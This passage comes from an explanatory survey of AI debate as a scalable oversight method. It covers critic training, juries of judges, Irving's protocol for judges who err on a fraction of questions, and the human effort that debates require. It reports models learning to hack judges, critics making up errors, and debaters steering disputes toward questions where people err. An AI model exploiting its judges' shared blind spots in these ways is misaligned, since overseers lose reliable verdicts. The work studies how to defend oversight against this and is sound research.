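Julian Michael, who led the 2023 debate experiments, objected in a comment that this arrangement was closer to an assisted grader than to a debate, because nobody had to take the opposing side. He also suspected that the original metric, macro-F1, favoured debate by giving higher scores to judges who split their verdicts more evenly. Elasky and colleagues accepted the first point and responded to the second by publishing the balanced accuracies, which still showed gains for the same five of the eight pairings.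 They had not yet trained any models, so the experiments show how to get better verdicts from today's critics, but not what those critics would learn from being rewarded.

### Is it worth training the critic?

A developer could keep the critic fixed and train only the solver, which would remove the critic's incentive to hack the judge. Arcadia Alignment, a research group, tested a cheap substitute for training in which a program generates many answers and selects those that score well with the judge. If it draws *n* answers at random from a pool of *N*, allowing repeats, and keeps the best, it selects the answer ranked *r*, counting up from the worst, with probability

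(*r*/*N*)ⁿ − ((*r* − 1)/*N*)ⁿ.

With ten draws from a pool of 50, the judge's favourite answer has an 18.3% chance of being selected, compared with 2% for a single draw. The group applied this selection pressure separately to solutions, critiques and the solver's replies.

On programming problems, selecting solutions by the judge's score alone lowered accuracy. Adding a critic prevented this drop, and letting the solver reply raised accuracy further. On formal proofs, the critic also helped, but the solver's reply hurt. Selecting the most effective critiques did not clearly change solution accuracy on any of the three task types.

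This seems to favour a fixed critic, but Kenton and colleagues found in preliminary runs that frozen critics matched the baseline or did worse, and concluded that the critic must train alongside the solver. The two results may both be right, because long training can teach a model tricks it would never have tried on its own, which selecting from ten answers can't do. With enough training, a solver may eventually learn what a fixed critic always misses. Arcadia Alignment also used only 28 questions in its main experiments, and says it may have put too little pressure on the solver to reveal the value of a better critic.

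Longer debates may help for a similar reason. Elasky and colleagues found no benefit from further replies when nobody was under pressure to win. Kenton and colleagues also found no benefit with their ordinary judge. With the weakened judge, however, a reply from the solver made verdicts more reliable and answers more accurate, even though both sides used emphatic language and the critic made up errors. A reply probably matters most when the judge can't spot a false objection without help.

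### Would a jury be harder to hack?

Carro and colleagues credit the theoretical case for juries to Voudouris, Witte and Akata (2026), who they say showed that systematic errors in judgment could let dishonest debaters win, argued that diverse juries might reduce the risk, and called for urgent work on solutions.

A jury might help. Suppose a developer draws seven judges at random from a large pool for each debate and lets the majority decide. By the same arithmetic as in Condorcet's theorem, a misleading argument that fools 30% of the pool would win only 12.6% of the time, so training would be much less likely to reinforce it. Drawing new judges each time also matters, because a debater facing a fixed panel only needs to learn what misleads four particular judges.

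But an argument that fools 70% of the pool would win 87.4% of the time, so the panel increases the reward for exploiting mistakes that most judges share. Because training reinforces whatever earns the most reward, a panel whose judges share a few such mistakes could teach a model to exploit them.

In the training experiments, Kenton and colleagues used a weak kind of panel made up of eight votes from separate runs of the same judge, and the baseline solver still learned to hack it. A jury of different models should do better, though shared errors would limit the gain.

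Another result from Kenton and colleagues makes shared habits more worrying. When they trained a model on only a fifth of the problems, its ability to please the judge carried over to new problems better than its mathematical skill did. They suggest that a judge's weaknesses may be similar across problems, while each problem needs its own mathematics. If most members of a jury shared such a weakness, a model could exploit it across a whole training set.

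None of these experiments trained debaters against a panel of different models. Carro and colleagues tested human and AI panels, but the debaters hadn't been trained against them, so the results don't show whether a panel's verdict would stay reliable under that training. A useful experiment would train debaters against some judges and hold others out. If approval rose among the training judges but stayed flat or fell among the held-out judges, that would warn the developer of judge hacking, even without an answer key. This test would miss errors that both groups share, so including people among the held-out judges would help.

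### Judges who are wrong on a small share of questions

If judges will always have some blind spots, a protocol could be designed to tolerate them. In a 2025 post for UK AISI, Irving assumes that people are wrong on at most a fraction *ε* of questions, but that nobody knows which ones. If people are systematically wrong about a question, the protocol has to reach its conclusion through different questions.

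Irving's protocol lets Bob, who attacks Alice's claim, overrule the human answer on a fraction *ε* of questions. Cliff, a snapshot of Bob, fixes these choices. If both debaters had unlimited computing power, Alice could win exactly when some argument for her claim would survive errors in any fraction *ε* of the human answers. An argument that depends on one human answer would usually fail, because Bob could overrule that answer. An argument with several independent lines of support could survive if Bob couldn't overrule enough answers to defeat them all. Irving is less sure what happens when the debaters have realistic computing limits.

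The rule needs a set of questions on which to measure *ε*, and the choice of questions can determine whether the rule offers any protection. Suppose *ε* is measured on the questions people normally face, and people are wrong on 1% of those. Trained debaters might steer their disputes towards strange questions that make up only 0.5% of the normal ones. People could then be wrong about every question the debaters bring them, and the assumption of a 1% error rate would still be true.

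If people are normally wrong on a fraction *ε* of questions, and no question comes up more than *K* times as often in trained debates as it does normally, then people are wrong on at most *Kε* of the questions they face in those debates. With *ε* at 1% and *K* at 20, the bound is 20%. But *K* has no obvious ceiling, because a question that almost never arises normally could become common in debates.

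The other option is to measure how often people err on the questions that trained debaters raise. The developer can observe these questions directly, whereas the full range of normal questions may be unknown. This measurement is closer to what an overseer needs, but further training can change the questions, so the estimate of *ε* would need to be updated regularly. Both options still assume that people are wrong on no more than *ε* of the questions.

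The computer scientist Wei Dai objected that experiments can't confirm *ε* if nobody knows the right answers to many of the questions. He also offered an analogy that he found discouraging, though he wasn't sure it was relevant. In it, a perfect source of answers about whether computer programs ever stop running replaces the human judge, and the debate is about whether one particular program stops. If *ε* is a share of all possible programs, the programs relevant to this debate are such a tiny fraction that Bob could overrule every useful answer without using up his allowance. Alice would then lose unless she could prove her case without those answers.

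Dai's analogy assumes that Bob chooses what to overrule after seeing the question. He does see it first in Irving's snapshot version, because the protocol copies Bob only after the question is set. The analogy is therefore a serious problem for any version that measures *ε* over a very broad range of questions.

In his reply, Irving offered two ways to set *ε*. In some cases, teams with more expertise and time could produce better answers, which would give some idea of how often ordinary judges are wrong. This requires knowing the relevant range of questions, which he said is hard. The other way is to raise *ε* until the protocol stops being useful for the task, then lower it slightly. Irving said this option "isn't amazing". It shows how much error the protocol can tolerate and still be useful, but gives no evidence that people make fewer errors than that.

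A deliberating panel with expert input could serve as the better-resourced team in Irving's first suggestion. If the panel rechecked 299 questions drawn at random from debates between trained systems and found no errors in the ordinary judges' answers, the developer could be 95% confident that the judges were wrong less than 1% of the time. That confidence would be misplaced if the panel tended to miss the same errors as the judges.

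### Long arguments and the number of judgments

Debates can also fail when each human judgment is correct, because some arguments, called obfuscated arguments, have flaws that are too hard to find. Prover-estimator debate, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues proposed in 2025, avoids this for problems that break down stably enough into smaller claims, but it guarantees honesty only on average over many questions. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* extends the guarantee to every question in the same class. Suppose Alice claims that 66 of 99 papers support a conclusion, when fewer than half do. At least 17 of the 66 must not support it, so Bob has about a one in four chance of finding a bad paper by checking one of them at random. If she claims only 50 of 99, a single bad paper could overturn her case, and Bob might have to check all 50 to find it. The new protocol lets Bob win by showing that her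 argument is this fragile. Both guarantees are theorems about ideal players. When Guan and Hou trained language models on the prover-estimator game in *When Debate Fails*, they reported misaligned incentives even though they had carefully matched the rewards to the theory.

Theory also bears on how much human effort a panel would require. Carro and colleagues note that Brown-Cohen and colleagues (2026) analyse debate query complexity, the human effort that a debate requires. The protocol in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* gives a sense of the scale. If Alice splits each claim into 99 smaller ones three times over, she produces 970,299 final claims. A person judges only one of them per run. If Bob has at least a one in four chance of choosing a false claim at each of the three steps, a single run exposes a lie at least one time in 64. At that minimum rate, catching a lie with 95% probability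 would take 191 runs, and so 191 judgments. Having seven people judge each final claim would raise the total to 1,337. If the number of judgments is fixed, a developer must choose between more judges per claim and more claims, and extra judges are worth adding only if they are likely to catch one another's mistakes.
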